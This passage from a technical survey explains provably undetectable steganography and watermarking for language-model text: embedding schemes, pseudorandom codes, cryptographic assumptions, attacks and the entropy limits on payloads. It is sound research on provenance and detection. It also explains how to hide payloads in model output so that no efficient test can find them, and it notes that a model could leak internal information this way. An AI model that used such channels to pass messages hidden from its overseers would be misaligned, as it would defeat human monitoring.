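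iMEC's measured KL divergence was no larger than the rounding error of 64-bit arithmetic on any source. Arithmetic coding and ADG had divergences many orders of magnitude larger, as did Meteor on text, speech and images. With 20-bit blocks, iMEC also used more of the available entropy than the other methods on those three kinds of data, so exactness did not mean a smaller payload in these tests. However, choosing tokens took about ten times as long as running the model when the blocks were 20 bits, compared with about a tenth as long when they were 10 bits.

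Arithmetic coding and Meteor got stuck in apparently endless loops about 3% of the time. The researchers discarded those runs, which may have made the two methods look more efficient than they are. iMEC can make decoding errors because the value Bob finds most probable can be wrong. In these tests, the sender stopped once each block's remaining entropy fell below 0.1, which kept errors below one in a million bits.

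iMEC was less reliable with larger models. Pang and Bai (2025), in *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling*, reimplemented it for versions of Mistral, Qwen2 and Llama 3 with about 7 billion parameters. Bob recovered between 84% and 99.9% of the bits correctly. iMEC took between 3.5 and 5.9 seconds per token, compared with about 0.03 seconds for ordinary sampling, and much of the delay was due to these models' larger vocabularies.

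### Shifting the random number

Newer methods avoid the coupling table by changing how the software draws a token. Ordinary sampling can draw a random number r between 0 and 1 and choose the token whose segment contains it. If Alice and Bob both know r, Alice can add an amount that depends on the message, wrapping around to 0 if the sum reaches 1. Adding any fixed amount to a uniform number in this way leaves it uniform, so each token keeps its ordinary probability whatever the message is.

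*Discop*, by Ding, Chen and colleagues, describes this as choosing between shifted copies of the model's distribution. Alice uses r to send 0 and r + 1/2 to send 1. In the example with "the" and "a", "the" occupies the range from 0 to 0.9. If r is 0.45, then 0 gives "the" and 1 gives "a", because 0.95 is above 0.9. If r is 0.2, both bits give "the", so Bob can't tell which was sent. He knows that the bit did not get through, so Alice can send it again with the next token. The two words differ for a fifth of all values of r, so the token carries 0.2 bits on average. This is more than the 0.108 bits of the best one-bit coupling because Bob also knows r, whereas Theorem 2 assumes that the sender's coin tosses are private.

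When one token is much more likely than the others, the copies overlap and much of the entropy is wasted. Discop reduces this waste by arranging the tokens in a binary tree and making a series of two-way choices. *SparSamp* (2025) instead spreads a fixed-length block of bits over several tokens, continuing until only one value of the block is consistent with them.

*Shimmer* (Bai, Pang and colleagues, 2025) treats the message as a binary fraction and narrows down its value with each token. In the paper's example, the message begins 01010101, which is about 0.333. Alice adds the shared random number, 0.4, to get 0.733, which falls in the segment from 0.7 to 1 and gives the word "Hello". Bob subtracts 0.4 from both ends of the segment and learns that the message lies between 0.3 and 0.6. After another token of probability 0.3, the range narrows to between 0.3 and 0.39. Both ends begin with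 01 in binary, so Bob knows the first two bits. The method then rescales the interval and continues, without losing the leftover information.

Wrapping around sometimes splits Bob's interval into two pieces. The basic version of Shimmer does not use the tokens where this happens to narrow the message down, but an improved version records which values they ruled out.

The range-coding method is similar but treats the whole message as one large integer. For each token, it shifts the number by a fresh random fraction of the current interval. This removes the rounding error of arithmetic coding. Alice and Bob must agree on the message length beforehand, and the software needs high-precision arithmetic to avoid decoding errors.

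### Keeping a list of candidates

The methods above need the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not reveal. Pang and Bai's method needs only a service that accepts a seed, a number that determines the model's random choices. Suppose Alice wants to send a message beginning with 10. She uses the key to derive a different seed for each of the candidates 00, 01, 10 and 11, generates one token with each seed, and publishes the token for 10. All four tokens are ordinary samples, so the published one is too.

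Bob repeats the four requests and crosses out every candidate whose token does not match. Several may remain, because different seeds often give the same token. When the list gets short, both sides replace each remaining candidate with two longer ones, one with a 0 added and one with a 1, and continue. At the end of the text, Bob keeps the bits that all the remaining candidates share.

A token with probability p leaves about a fraction p of the candidates, so it reveals about log₂(1/p) bits, which is its surprisal. This approximation is more reliable with a longer list. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* allows about a million candidates, and with that many, the surviving fraction rarely exceeds p by more than half a percentage point. It draws the samples directly from the model's probabilities and appends a check sequence to the message so that Bob can find the right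 candidate at the end.

Pang and Bai used lists of up to 512 candidates in their main tests. Drawing several hundred samples from one set of probabilities is quick on a local model, but a remote service might need a separate request for each sample. Several providers also promise only that they will try to return the same output for the same seed, and any discrepancy can make Bob discard the true message. Pang and Bai therefore recommend running the model on a server the user controls.

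### Rates and speeds

The range-coding paper compared seven methods on Llama-2-7b, using 128-bit messages and 1,000 texts per method. Every method chose from the model's full vocabulary. The zeros in the table come from proofs.

| Method | KL divergence (bits per token) | Payload (bits per token) | Entropy used | Speed (bits per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic coding | 0.0007 | 3.53 | 100% | 104 |
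| ADG | 0.0002 | 2.41 | 68% | 21 |
| Meteor | 0.0124 | 2.42 | 69% | 99 |
| iMEC | 0 | 2.48 | 72% | 10 |
| Discop with tree | 0 | 3.33 | 96% | 26 |
| SparSamp | 0 | 3.38 | 98% | 326 |
| Range coding with shifts | 0 | 3.57 | 101% | 146 |

The 101% is a sampling error. On GPT-2, whose next tokens have more entropy, the range-coding method carried 5.93 bits per token at 1,555 bits per second. The method is slower for long messages, and its speed fell to 46 bits per second for an 8,192-bit message on Llama-2-7b.

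Meteor's divergence adds up to about 12 bits over 1,000 tokens, which is more than enough for a well-designed test to detect. Yet Pang and Bai describe Meteor as computationally secure. The software may partly explain this discrepancy, since Ding and colleagues found that the published programs for arithmetic coding and Meteor truncate, rescale and round the model's probabilities before choosing a token.

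Chat models answering questions have much less entropy. In Pang and Bai's tests with a question-answering dataset, their method carried 0.90 bits per token on Mistral, 1.88 on Qwen2 and 0.66 on Llama 3, which was over 90% of the entropy in each case. There were no decoding errors, and the method was not noticeably slower than ordinary sampling. Hiding 128 bits would take about 195 tokens at the Llama 3 rate, but only 36 at the range-coding method's rate on Llama-2-7b.

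Bai and colleagues tested Shimmer with sampling limited to the 100 most probable tokens, so it preserves that sampler's distribution and not the full model's. The improved version carried 1.35 bits per token on Llama 3, 1.87 on Llama 2 and 1.16 on Mistral, which is 73% to 78% of the entropy. Discop with a tree carried more per token on all three models, including 1.59 bits on Llama 3. But on Llama 3 it took 177 milliseconds per token and Shimmer took 36, so Shimmer sent about four times as many bits per second.

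The resulting texts look ordinary in likelihood tests. On Llama-2-7b, the median perplexity was 75.2 with the range-coding method, 73.4 with SparSamp and 75.0 with ordinary sampling. Classifiers trained to recognise texts from the first two methods were right between 48% and 53% of the time across three language models. These results are much weaker evidence than the proofs, because a classifier can miss a real difference. In Pang and Bai's tests, a trained detector reached an F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, of only 52% to 54% against Meteor and 52% to 55% against iMEC. Yet iMEC's token choices should match the model's probabilities exactly, leaving no difference to detect. The iMEC texts also had more varied wording than ordinary samples, so the detector may have picked up something other than the choice of tokens, such as where the texts ended.

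### Exact and computational guarantees

*A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) lists iMEC, Discop, SparSamp and the range-coding method as leaving the distribution unchanged at every step, and ADG and Meteor as changing it. This classification assumes truly random numbers.

iMEC is exact for the whole text with a fresh random key only as long as the payload, because Bob does not need to know Alice's coin tosses. The shifting methods need a new shared random number for every token, which would make a truly random key much longer than the payload. In practice they stretch a short key with a pseudorandom generator, and their overall security is computational. The same is true of the methods that keep a list of candidates, and of iMEC if it encrypts the payload with a short key.

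The security proof for Shimmer follows the same pattern as the one for rejection sampling. It replaces the pseudorandom numbers with truly random ones, after which removing the message changes nothing. The result is ordinary sampling, apart from a rounding error that shrinks exponentially with the number of random bits. The proof in *SparSamp* also relies on its pseudorandom generator.

### What the scheme assumes

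Schroeder de Witt and colleagues name three assumptions that limit their result: the observer only reads the texts, the text reaches the receiver unaltered, and everyone knows the exact distribution of covertext. The second is needed because even small edits can destroy the message.

The last assumption, which Cachin also cautioned about, is often unrealistic for human communication because what counts as normal changes with time and context. These changes also make anomalies harder for an observer to recognise. The researchers therefore consider the method best suited to covertext that someone can model accurately. This condition holds for a likelihood test against a base model, because the test uses the base model's distribution to define what is normal.

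Even unaltered text can cause problems for the receiver, because there are often several ways to divide the same string into tokens. If Bob's software chooses a different division from the one Alice's model produced, his probabilities no longer match hers. According to Yan and colleagues, it is still an open problem to keep the distribution unchanged and read the message without errors while using little computation. A method called SyncPool achieves the first two, but its computing time grows somewhat faster than the number of candidate tokens.

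## Watermarks that no efficient test can find

Most of the schemes in the previous section need a receiver who can rerun the model from the same prompt. But a teacher checking whether an essay came from a particular model has only the essay. In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) showed that a model's operator can mark its texts so that someone with a secret key can recognise the mark without knowing the prompt or running the model. No efficient test can find the mark without the key.

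### Undetectability, soundness and completeness

A watermarking scheme consists of three programs. One generates a key, another uses the key to generate marked responses, and the third, the detector, uses the key to test whether a text is marked. The requirements depend on a security parameter λ, the length of the key in bits, which is 128 in the examples below.

Undetectability is close to Hopper and colleagues' definition of secure steganography. A tester sends prompts to the original model and to a second system, which is either the same model or the marked version, and may choose each prompt after reading earlier answers. The watermark is undetectable if no efficient tester has more than a negligible advantage in telling which the second system is. However, many steganographic schemes assume that the covertext always has some entropy, whereas a watermark has to stay hidden even when the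 tester chooses a prompt with only one possible answer.

Watermarked text therefore has the same surprisal and quality as unmarked text on every efficiently computable measure, because an efficient test could use any difference to detect the watermark.

Soundness protects people who write their own texts. It requires that, for any text written without knowledge of the key, the detector has only a negligible chance of flagging the text when the key is chosen at random.

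Completeness means that the detector finds the mark, but the definition cannot require this for every response. If the model always answers a question with "Paris", any change to the answer would be noticeable. The requirement therefore covers only responses of length L whose surprisal is at least some bound b(L). The chance that the model writes such a response and the detector fails to find the mark must be negligible. The bound applies to the surprisal of the particular response because no undetectable scheme can mark texts of low surprisal, as the same paper proves.

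### Redrawing until the hash is zero

The simplest scheme in the paper uses a keyed hash, a function that turns any text into b bits that look random to anyone without the key. The program draws whole responses from the model until it finds one whose hash is all zeros, and publishes that one. The detector checks whether a text's hash is all zeros, which happens with probability 2^(−b) for an unrelated text.

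With b = 10, the program needs 1,024 draws on average, about as much selection as the kettle company used when it picked the best of 1,023 descriptions. Given the key, the distribution of published texts has a KL divergence of 10 bits from the base model.

Without the key, the difference can't be seen as long as the model does not repeat itself. If the hash is truly random, each new text passes with probability 1/1,024 whatever its content, so the first text to pass is an ordinary sample. This no longer holds when texts repeat, which was the problem with Hopper and colleagues' first rejection-sampling scheme.

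To make repeats rare enough, the program marks only responses with more than 6λ bits of surprisal, which is 768 bits for λ = 128. It first draws one response. If the surprisal is 768 bits or less, it publishes the response unmarked. Otherwise, it publishes the response if its hash is zero, or keeps drawing until it finds one with a hash of zero and more than 768 bits of surprisal. The first draw determines whether the published response exceeds the threshold, so both kinds appear as often as they would without the watermark.

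If the model writes responses above the threshold with probability below 2⁻¹²⁸, no tester will ever see one. Otherwise, each such response makes up at most 2⁻⁶⁴⁰ of its class. Even a tester who made 2¹²⁸ queries, each needing 2¹²⁸ draws, would have about one chance in 2¹²⁹ of causing a repeat.

The scheme is mainly useful for explaining the idea. The kettle descriptions have only about 400 bits of surprisal, so nearly all of them would be published unmarked. A false alarm rate of 1 in 1,024 is also too high for accusing students, and each halving of that rate doubles the number of draws. In practice the hash is a pseudorandom function, which looks random only to efficient programs. The proof therefore works only if the program that draws the responses is also efficient, which limits how large b can be.

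### One secret number per bit

The main scheme marks a response one bit at a time as the model writes it. It first gives each token a binary code, which is 17 bits long for a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. In the toy weather model, "fine", "cold", "wet" and "dull" could have the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11. The first bit is 1 with probability 1/4, and if it is 0, the second bit is 1 with probability 1/3. Drawing the two bits in turn gives each word its usual probability.

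Let p(1) be the model's probability that the next bit is 1. The key supplies a secret number u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The program writes 1 if u is at most p(1), and 0 otherwise. The bit is therefore 1 with probability exactly p(1), as in ordinary sampling.

The detector has the text and the secret numbers but not the model's probabilities. In marked text, ones tend to go with small values of u and zeros with large ones, so the detector scores each bit as ln(1/u) if it is 1 and ln(1/(1 − u)) if it is 0, then adds up the scores.

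In unmarked text, u has nothing to do with the bit, so the average score is the integral of ln(1/u) from 0 to 1, which is 1. In marked text, writing p for p(1), the bit is 1 when u lies between 0 and p, and 0 when 1 − u lies between 0 and 1 − p. The average score is therefore

∫₀^p ln(1/u) du + ∫₀^(1−p) ln(1/u) du = [p − p ln p] + [(1 − p) − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)] = 1 + ln(2) × H(p),

where H(p) is the entropy of the bit.

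| p(1) | Entropy (bits) | Average score, unmarked | Average score, marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.847 + 0.847 = 1.693 |
| 0.9 | 0.469 | 1 | 0.995 + 0.330 = 1.325 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A bit that the model was certain to write carries no mark.

A similar result holds for each individual text. If a marked bit is 1, then u is at most p(1), so the score is at least ln(1/p(1)), which is the bit's surprisal multiplied by ln 2. The rest of the score has the same distribution as an unmarked bit's score. A marked text therefore scores higher than unmarked text of the same length, on average by ln 2 times its own surprisal. Surprisal, which a likelihood test examines, thus also determines how strong a mark the text can carry.

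Unmarked text of L bits scores L on average, with a standard deviation of √L. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds L + λ√L. With λ = 128, the probability of a false alarm in one check is at most 0.8¹²⁸, or about 4 in 10 trillion.

Theorem 1 in the paper states that for any language model, the full scheme is undetectable, sound, and complete for responses whose surprisal is at least on the order of λ√L. In the proof, 4λ√L/ln 2 bits are enough. Long enough texts qualify, because surprisal usually grows in proportion to length, while this bound grows only with the square root of length. But if each token is encoded in 17 bits and carries one bit of entropy, the guarantee would first apply at around nine million tokens. A detector with a threshold of six standard deviations would already catch about half of marked texts at 1,300 tokens. Encoding common tokens in fewer bits would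 help further, because fewer bits would add noise to the score.

### The opening as an identifier

A list of secret numbers works for only one response. A pseudorandom function F can supply an endless list, with F(j) as the number for bit j, but then the model would always give the same response to the same prompt. Each response therefore needs its own identifier r, so that the secret numbers can be F(r, j). If r were a counter, the operator would have to maintain it and the detector would have to try every value. A random label would also have to be known to the detector, and printing it in the text would reveal the watermark.

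Christ, Gunn and Zamir take r from the opening of the response. The program samples the first tokens with ordinary randomness and adds up their surprisal. When the total reaches λ bits, it sets r to the text so far and begins watermarking. The detector has no record of where the opening ended, so it tries every possible opening and reports a watermark if the rest of the text scores high enough for any of them.

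The mark stays hidden even over many queries. Suppose again that F is truly random. The opening of each response is an ordinary sample. The rest uses fresh random numbers, so it is also an ordinary sample, unless the same opening has already served as an identifier. An old opening can become an identifier again only if it has at least 128 bits of surprisal under the new prompt, which means that the model writes it with a probability of at most 2^(−128). After a billion responses, the chance that any two share an identifier is still less than one in 10²⁰. An efficient tester could not notice if a pseudorandom function replaced the random one.

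This argument holds whatever prompts the tester uses. For example, a tester could ask the model to recite a famous poem before writing a story, so that all the responses begin alike. The poem has almost no surprisal, so the program keeps sampling normally until the story has supplied the 128 bits.

Theorem 2 extends the result to excerpts by using each stretch of text with enough surprisal as the identifier for the next stretch. An excerpt with at least 8λ√L/ln 2 bits of surprisal, where L is now the length of the excerpt, must contain two complete neighbouring stretches, one to supply the identifier and one to carry the mark. The detector tries every combination of boundaries, and the number of combinations grows with the cube of the length. Both theorems assume only that one-way functions exist.

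### Marks that leave a trace

The watermark that Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced earlier in 2023 changes the model's probabilities. A hash function selects about half of the vocabulary as favoured tokens, the program raises their probability, and the detector counts them. According to Christ, Gunn and Zamir, it was the first watermark for language models with any formal guarantee, but this only limits how much the distribution changes.

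The change is easy to detect. Suppose the program doubles the weight of favoured tokens, and only the first of two equally likely words is favoured. That word's probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3. A tester who sends the same prompt 100 times can expect to see the word about 67 times instead of 50, and doesn't need the key to notice. Averaging over all possible keys doesn't restore the original probabilities either. If the words have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and the hash favours each independently with probability 1/2, the first word's average probability becomes 0.891 instead of 0.9.

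Other watermarks preserve the distribution only if texts do not overlap. Christ, Gunn and Zamir write that a scheme the computer scientist Scott Aaronson worked on appears to preserve it only if no two responses share a passage of a certain length. A tester who chooses the prompts can force such overlaps.

A few dozen identical queries can expose the scheme that uses a fixed list of secret numbers. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, point out that the operator can reduce repetition by using more lists, but the detector must then check the text against every list. If the detector runs in polynomial time, some polynomial-time tester can find the mark without the key.

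### From a mark to a payload

*Excuse me, sir?* (Zamir, 2024) adapts the main scheme to send an arbitrary payload. Giving each possible payload its own watermarking key would require about a million keys for a 20-bit payload, and the detector would have to try them all.

Zamir's method sends the payload one bit at a time. To send a bit b, the program uses F(j, b) instead of F(j) as the secret number for position j. The reader computes two running scores for the text, one assuming that b is 0 and the other that b is 1. Only the correct score tends to rise above its expected value. When one of the scores exceeds its expected value by a chosen number of standard deviations, the reader records the corresponding bit and starts again for the next one. Each bit takes more text in passages with little entropy. The program that writes the text can compute the same scores, so both move to the next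 bit at the same point.

If the threshold is around λ standard deviations, errors almost never happen, but a text of length L carries only about L/λ bits. With a lower threshold, the payload grows in proportion to the length of the text, but the reader sometimes records the wrong symbol. The program can always compute what the reader will record, so it can correct mistakes as it goes by using a third symbol, a backspace. If the payload is 101 and the second bit comes out as 1, the reader has 11, and the program then sends a backspace, a 0 and a 1. Each correct symbol advances the message by one step and each error undoes one step, so n symbols with e errors deliver at least the first n − 2e bits of the payload.

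The payload affects which secret numbers the program uses, but the program never uses the same number twice, so the text looks like an ordinary sample whatever the payload is. To handle many queries, Zamir adds a random opening as before, then a passage with a plain mark that shows the reader where the opening ended. Zamir proves that this version is undetectable and that the payload grows in proportion to the length of the text, if surprisal is spread fairly evenly through it.

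In one example, Llama 2 wrote an email asking a professor for an easier exam, and about 150 words of it contained the user's initials as 10 hidden bits. The methods in the previous section carry many times more bits, but recovering a message with Zamir's method requires only the text and the key. Zamir notes that even a model running offline could leak internal information this way to anyone with the key who later sees its responses. Small edits can destroy the message, a weakness the method shares with the watermark it extends.

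### Codewords that look random

Changing a single word in the opening changes the identifier, which makes every secret number wrong. In the "emoji attack", a user asks the model to put an emoji between every two words and then deletes the emojis. The remaining text no longer contains the openings the detector needs to compute the secret numbers.

Christ and Gunn solved this problem with a pseudorandom code. An ordinary error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it after some bits have changed, but this redundancy creates a visible pattern. In a pseudorandom code, only someone with the key can find the pattern, and any number of codewords look like random bits to everyone else.

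The key is a secret list of parity checks. Each check requires a small set of positions, such as 2, 5 and 9, to contain an even number of ones. The encoder picks a random string that satisfies every check, then flips each bit with a small probability. It also XORs the result with a fixed random string, which the decoder removes before applying the checks. Without this step, special strings such as all zeros would always pass.

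The decoder counts how many checks the string satisfies. An unrelated string satisfies about half. If each bit of a codeword has changed with probability 1/2 − ε, a check on t positions still holds with probability 1/2 + (2ε)^t/2. With 10% of bits changed, this probability is 76% for t = 3 and 55% for t = 10. Given 10,000 checks on 10 positions each, an unrelated string would satisfy 5,000 of them, give or take 50, and a damaged codeword about 5,540.

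Small sets survive more damage, but they are easier to find. An observer with many codewords could try every set of positions and see which show a bias. A codeword of 16,384 bits has about 7 × 10¹¹ sets of three positions and 4 × 10³⁵ sets of ten. Christ and Gunn let the set size, t, grow with the logarithm of the codeword's length, which is about the most the decoder can tolerate.

The program then biases the model's choices towards a codeword. Each bit of the text has a corresponding codeword bit x. If p(1) is at most 1/2, the program writes 1 with probability 2p(1) when x is 1, and never when x is 0. If p(1) is greater than 1/2, it always writes 1 when x is 1, and writes 1 with probability 2p(1) − 1 when x is 0. When p(1) is 0.9, the program writes 1 with probability 1 if x is 1 and 0.8 if x is 0, so the average for a random x is still 0.9. This is the same coupling we used for "the" and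 "a" in the previous section.

The text is therefore a noisy copy of the codeword, and the detector only has to count the parity checks that the text satisfies. Every response gets a fresh codeword, so the text doesn't need a random opening. If the codewords were truly random, the texts would have exactly the model's distribution, so any efficient test that found the watermark would also distinguish codewords from random bits.

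Substituting a word now damages only that word's bits, which adds a little noise for the decoder. But the noise is already considerable. If the model gives every bit a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, the text disagrees with the codeword 40% of the time, and a check on three positions holds only 50.4% of the time. Reaching an excess of six standard deviations would then take more than half a million checks.

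Christ and Gunn also use the codes for steganography. Their scheme was the first for language models in which the message provably survives random substitutions, and the sender and receiver do not need to keep a synchronised counter.

### Insertions and deletions

Deleting a word does more damage than replacing it, because everything after it moves to a different position. Ordinary codes for this problem repeat each bit or insert regular markers, which would be easy to spot. Christ and Gunn instead replace each 1 in the codeword with a random block that has more ones than zeros, and each 0 with a random block that has more zeros than ones. If the codeword looks random, so does the whole sequence of blocks.

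The detector cuts the received text into as many equal pieces as there were original blocks and takes the majority bit in each. If the deletions are spread evenly, each piece still mostly overlaps with its original block, so its majority bit is right more than half the time. The parity checks can tolerate the remaining errors. The watermark survives any fixed rate of random deletions below 100% combined with any fixed rate of random bit substitutions below 50%, as long as the text is long enough, has enough entropy and does not repeat its words too often. It also withstands an emoji attack in which the emojis appear at random places.

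These results cover only random edits. In 2024, Golowich and Moitra built a code that survives a constant share of insertions, deletions and substitutions even if an adversary chooses them. But as Christ, Golowich and colleagues explain in *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025), the code needs a large alphabet that grows with the length of the codeword, and the resulting watermark needs a large amount of entropy in every word, while realistic text has only about one bit per word.

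The 2025 paper removes this limitation with a binary code. Its watermark works for any constant amount of entropy per token, and it survives edits to a constant share of the text, even if the person choosing the edits knows the key. The guaranteed share is small and scales roughly with the seventh power of the entropy per token, so halving the entropy reduces it by a factor of about 128.

### Hardness assumptions

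Christ and Gunn's codes rely on a problem called learning parity with noise (LPN). Someone chooses a secret string of bits and publishes many random subsets of its positions, along with whether the string has an odd number of ones in each subset. A fixed share of these answers are wrong. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the answers from random bits. Without the errors, anyone could find the secret by solving a system of linear equations.

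LPN hides the codewords only if the set of strings that the encoder chooses from also looks random. Christ and Gunn offer two ways to ensure this. One is to also assume planted XOR, which means that efficient algorithms cannot find a small parity check hidden in an otherwise random set of strings. The other makes the set provably almost random but uses much shorter LPN secrets, so it requires LPN to be subexponentially hard, which here means resisting attacks that take up to about 2^√n steps for a secret of n bits.

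Several schemes use the same assumptions. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) assumes subexponential hardness for a version of LPN with a fixed number of wrong answers. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) builds a code for insertions and deletions on top of any code that handles substitutions, without further assumptions. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) also cites subexponential LPN as the basis for pseudorandom codes.

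| Scheme | Changes it survives, up to a limit | Hardness assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023 | Cropping | One-way functions |
| Christ and Gunn, 2024 | Cropping, random substitutions and deletions | Subexponential LPN, or LPN and planted XOR |
| Golowich and Moitra, 2024 | Chosen edits, in texts with very high entropy | Pseudorandom functions that read only a few bits of their input |
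| Christ, Golowich and colleagues, 2025 | Chosen edits, even by someone with the key | Permuted codes |
| *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors*, 2026 | Insertions, deletions and substitutions | Those of the code it builds on |

One-way functions are the weakest of these assumptions, and they are probably not enough for codes that survive a constant fraction of errors. Christ, Golowich and colleagues report that two papers from 2025 ruled out any construction that uses one-way functions, public-key encryption or several stronger tools only as black boxes, without relying on how they work internally. *Black-Box Crypto is Useless for Pseudorandom Codes* (2025) adds that every code known at the time either had a quasipolynomial-time attack or relied on an ad hoc assumption. Such an attack takes about n^(log n) steps for codewords of length n, which grows faster than any polynomial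 but much more slowly than 2^√n. All these codes hide a pattern involving only about log n positions, so an observer can search for it.

Codes based on the permuted codes conjecture are meant to avoid small patterns. The code for chosen edits starts from Reed–Solomon codewords, which list the values of a random low-degree polynomial at many points. The encoder shuffles the positions, relabels the symbols at each position and replaces a constant share of them with random ones. The shuffling and relabelling are secret and the same for every codeword, so the key holder can undo them and use an ordinary decoder. The conjecture is that nobody else can efficiently tell these codewords from random strings.

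Christ, Golowich and colleagues found that leaving out the shuffling, the relabelling or the random replacements makes the conjecture false. One reason to believe the conjecture is that it follows from an earlier one that cryptographers had proposed for a different purpose. They also proved that, for small alphabets, a few codewords are almost perfectly random, but the proof does not extend to the large-alphabet codes that the watermark uses.

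### Attempts to break them

The first version of Christ and Gunn's paper relied on the planted XOR assumption with parameters for which it is false, as an anonymous reviewer noticed. Christ and Gunn changed the parameters without losing any of their results. Their construction based on LPN alone was not affected.

LPN itself has so far withstood attack. The classic algorithm for it combines published answers so that all but one of the secret bits cancel out. Each combination also raises the error rate, so the algorithm needs a very large number of answers. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) gives its running time as 2 to a power proportional to n/log n, where n is the number of secret bits. For a secret of 10,000 bits, n/log n is about 750. Christ and Gunn's assumption requires security only up to an exponent of around √n, which is 100 for the same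 secret. Both figures ignore constant factors.

Christ and Gunn's codes are much weaker at practical sizes than the theory suggests. In *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed that, with some parameters, they could detect the watermark in about 2²² operations, which takes a computer less than a second. They also found that the published method for generating keys often produces weak ones. Better parameters and a revised method would prevent these detection attacks, but resisting watermark removal at the usual 128-bit level would require codewords of more than 2²⁴ bits, far longer than any response from current models. When they built the watermark into a version of DeepSeek, the text had too little entropy for the original detector to find the mark.

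The proofs apply only to sufficiently large codes, so these attacks do not refute them. The attacks also start from a published encoding key, which a secret sender would keep private. But secrecy does not protect codes whose parity checks each cover very few positions. Christ, Golowich and colleagues point out that one image watermark used checks on only three positions, so an observer could recover the key from the marked images alone.

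No attack on the permuted codes conjecture appears to have been published by December 2026, but the conjecture is only a year old. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2026) disproved a related idea, roughly that a randomly shuffled pattern hidden from simple statistics is hidden from every efficient test. The counterexample also uses an algebraic code. This weakens the case for trusting permuted codes by analogy, though it does not break them.

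AI systems have recently found attacks on other kinds of cryptography. In November 2026, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on lattice-based encryption. According to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), the attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe and affects only lattice-based methods, which none of the watermarks above use. An earlier result is more relevant to the simplest watermarks. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that in July an Anthropic model improved the known attacks on a shortened version of AES, a cipher often used as a pseudorandom function. This did not affect the full cipher, and an operator who lost confidence in it could switch to another pseudorandom function without changing the rest of the scheme.

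## What the guarantees require: entropy, a secret key and a limited observer

Every scheme described so far hides its mark or payload in the randomness of the model's output, so an answer that the model always gives word for word can carry neither. The proofs also require a key that stays secret, an observer with limited computing power, and a sender who can sample from the distribution that the observer treats as normal.

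### How much a text can carry

A payload can't be longer, on average, than the entropy of the text that carries it. Bob already has the key, so anything new he learns about the payload must come from the text, and on average he can't learn more bits from a text than its entropy. Under perfect security, that entropy equals the base model's. Computational security doesn't allow noticeably more, because average surprisal under the base model equals entropy plus KL divergence. Stegotexts with noticeably more entropy than the base model's texts would have a higher average surprisal, and a likelihood test would detect them.

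Hopper and colleagues' definition of a channel requires Alice's next few messages to have some entropy, whatever she has already sent. They measure this entropy by the surprisal of the most probable continuation. A model stuck in a loop would not meet this requirement.

Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, lowers the limit considerably. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured the effective number of choices per token, which is 2 raised to the average entropy in bits. For one series of models writing stories, training on example answers reduced this number from 4.05 to 2.35, and training on human preferences reduced it to 2.17. A 1,000-token story could therefore carry at most about 2,020 bits before post-training and 1,120 after, or roughly 250 and 140 characters of plain text. Science questions leave much less room, even in a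 base model.

| Task and model | Effective choices per token | Entropy (bits per token) | Limit for 1,000 tokens (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, before post-training | 4.05 | 2.02 | 2,020 |
| Stories, after preference training | 2.17 | 1.12 | 1,120 |
| Science questions, Llama-3-70B (base) | 1.31 | 0.39 | 390 |
| Science questions, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 1.28 | 0.36 | 360 |
| Science questions, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 1.23 | 0.30 | 300 |

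The science figures come from a temperature of 0.6, which makes probable tokens even more probable, so they are not directly comparable with the story figures. In both cases the software kept only the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of 90%.

A distribution-preserving payload leaves the output an ordinary sample from the model, so the relevant entropy is that of the model's predictions on its own output. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that this can be far lower than the entropy on other text. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median token entropy of 2.5 bits on web pages but 0.03 bits on its own chat answers. The base model's entropy was almost the same on the Instruct model's answers as on those of other models.

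The median entropy per token understates how large a payload an answer can carry, because a few tokens hold most of the entropy. *DLER* (2025) reports this pattern in answers to competition mathematics problems, where most tokens are nearly certain and the uncertain ones typically begin a new step of reasoning. A payload in such an answer would depend on a small share of its tokens.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning further reduces the available entropy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), it lowered the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics prompts, which resembled the training data. The drop was smaller on unrelated instructions. Rewarding entropy during training helped preserve it.

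Entropy also tends to fall as an answer gets longer, which Yang and colleagues found in both base and tuned models. When they replaced the beginning of an answer with random tokens, entropy jumped and then fell again. Unexpected news in the middle of a task also raised entropy, though less in heavily tuned models.

Post-training reduces the effective number of choices per token most at the start of an answer, where the number can fall from 12 to 1.2. The main watermark of Christ and colleagues starts marking only after the answer has accumulated 128 bits of surprisal, which takes about 36 tokens with 12 choices per token but about 490 with 1.2.

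### Why a high average is not enough for a watermark

Lemma 3 in Christ and colleagues' paper shows that a model can have high entropy and still produce almost nothing that a watermark could mark. Suppose a model gives an empty answer 99% of the time and otherwise writes 10,000 random bits. Its entropy is over 100 bits, yet no undetectable and sound watermark can mark noticeably more than 1% of its answers. This is because soundness requires that the detector almost never flag the empty answer, which the marked model must still give 99% of the time to be undetectable. Similarly, if an assistant nearly always refuses a request in the same words, such a watermark can mark few of its answers to that request.

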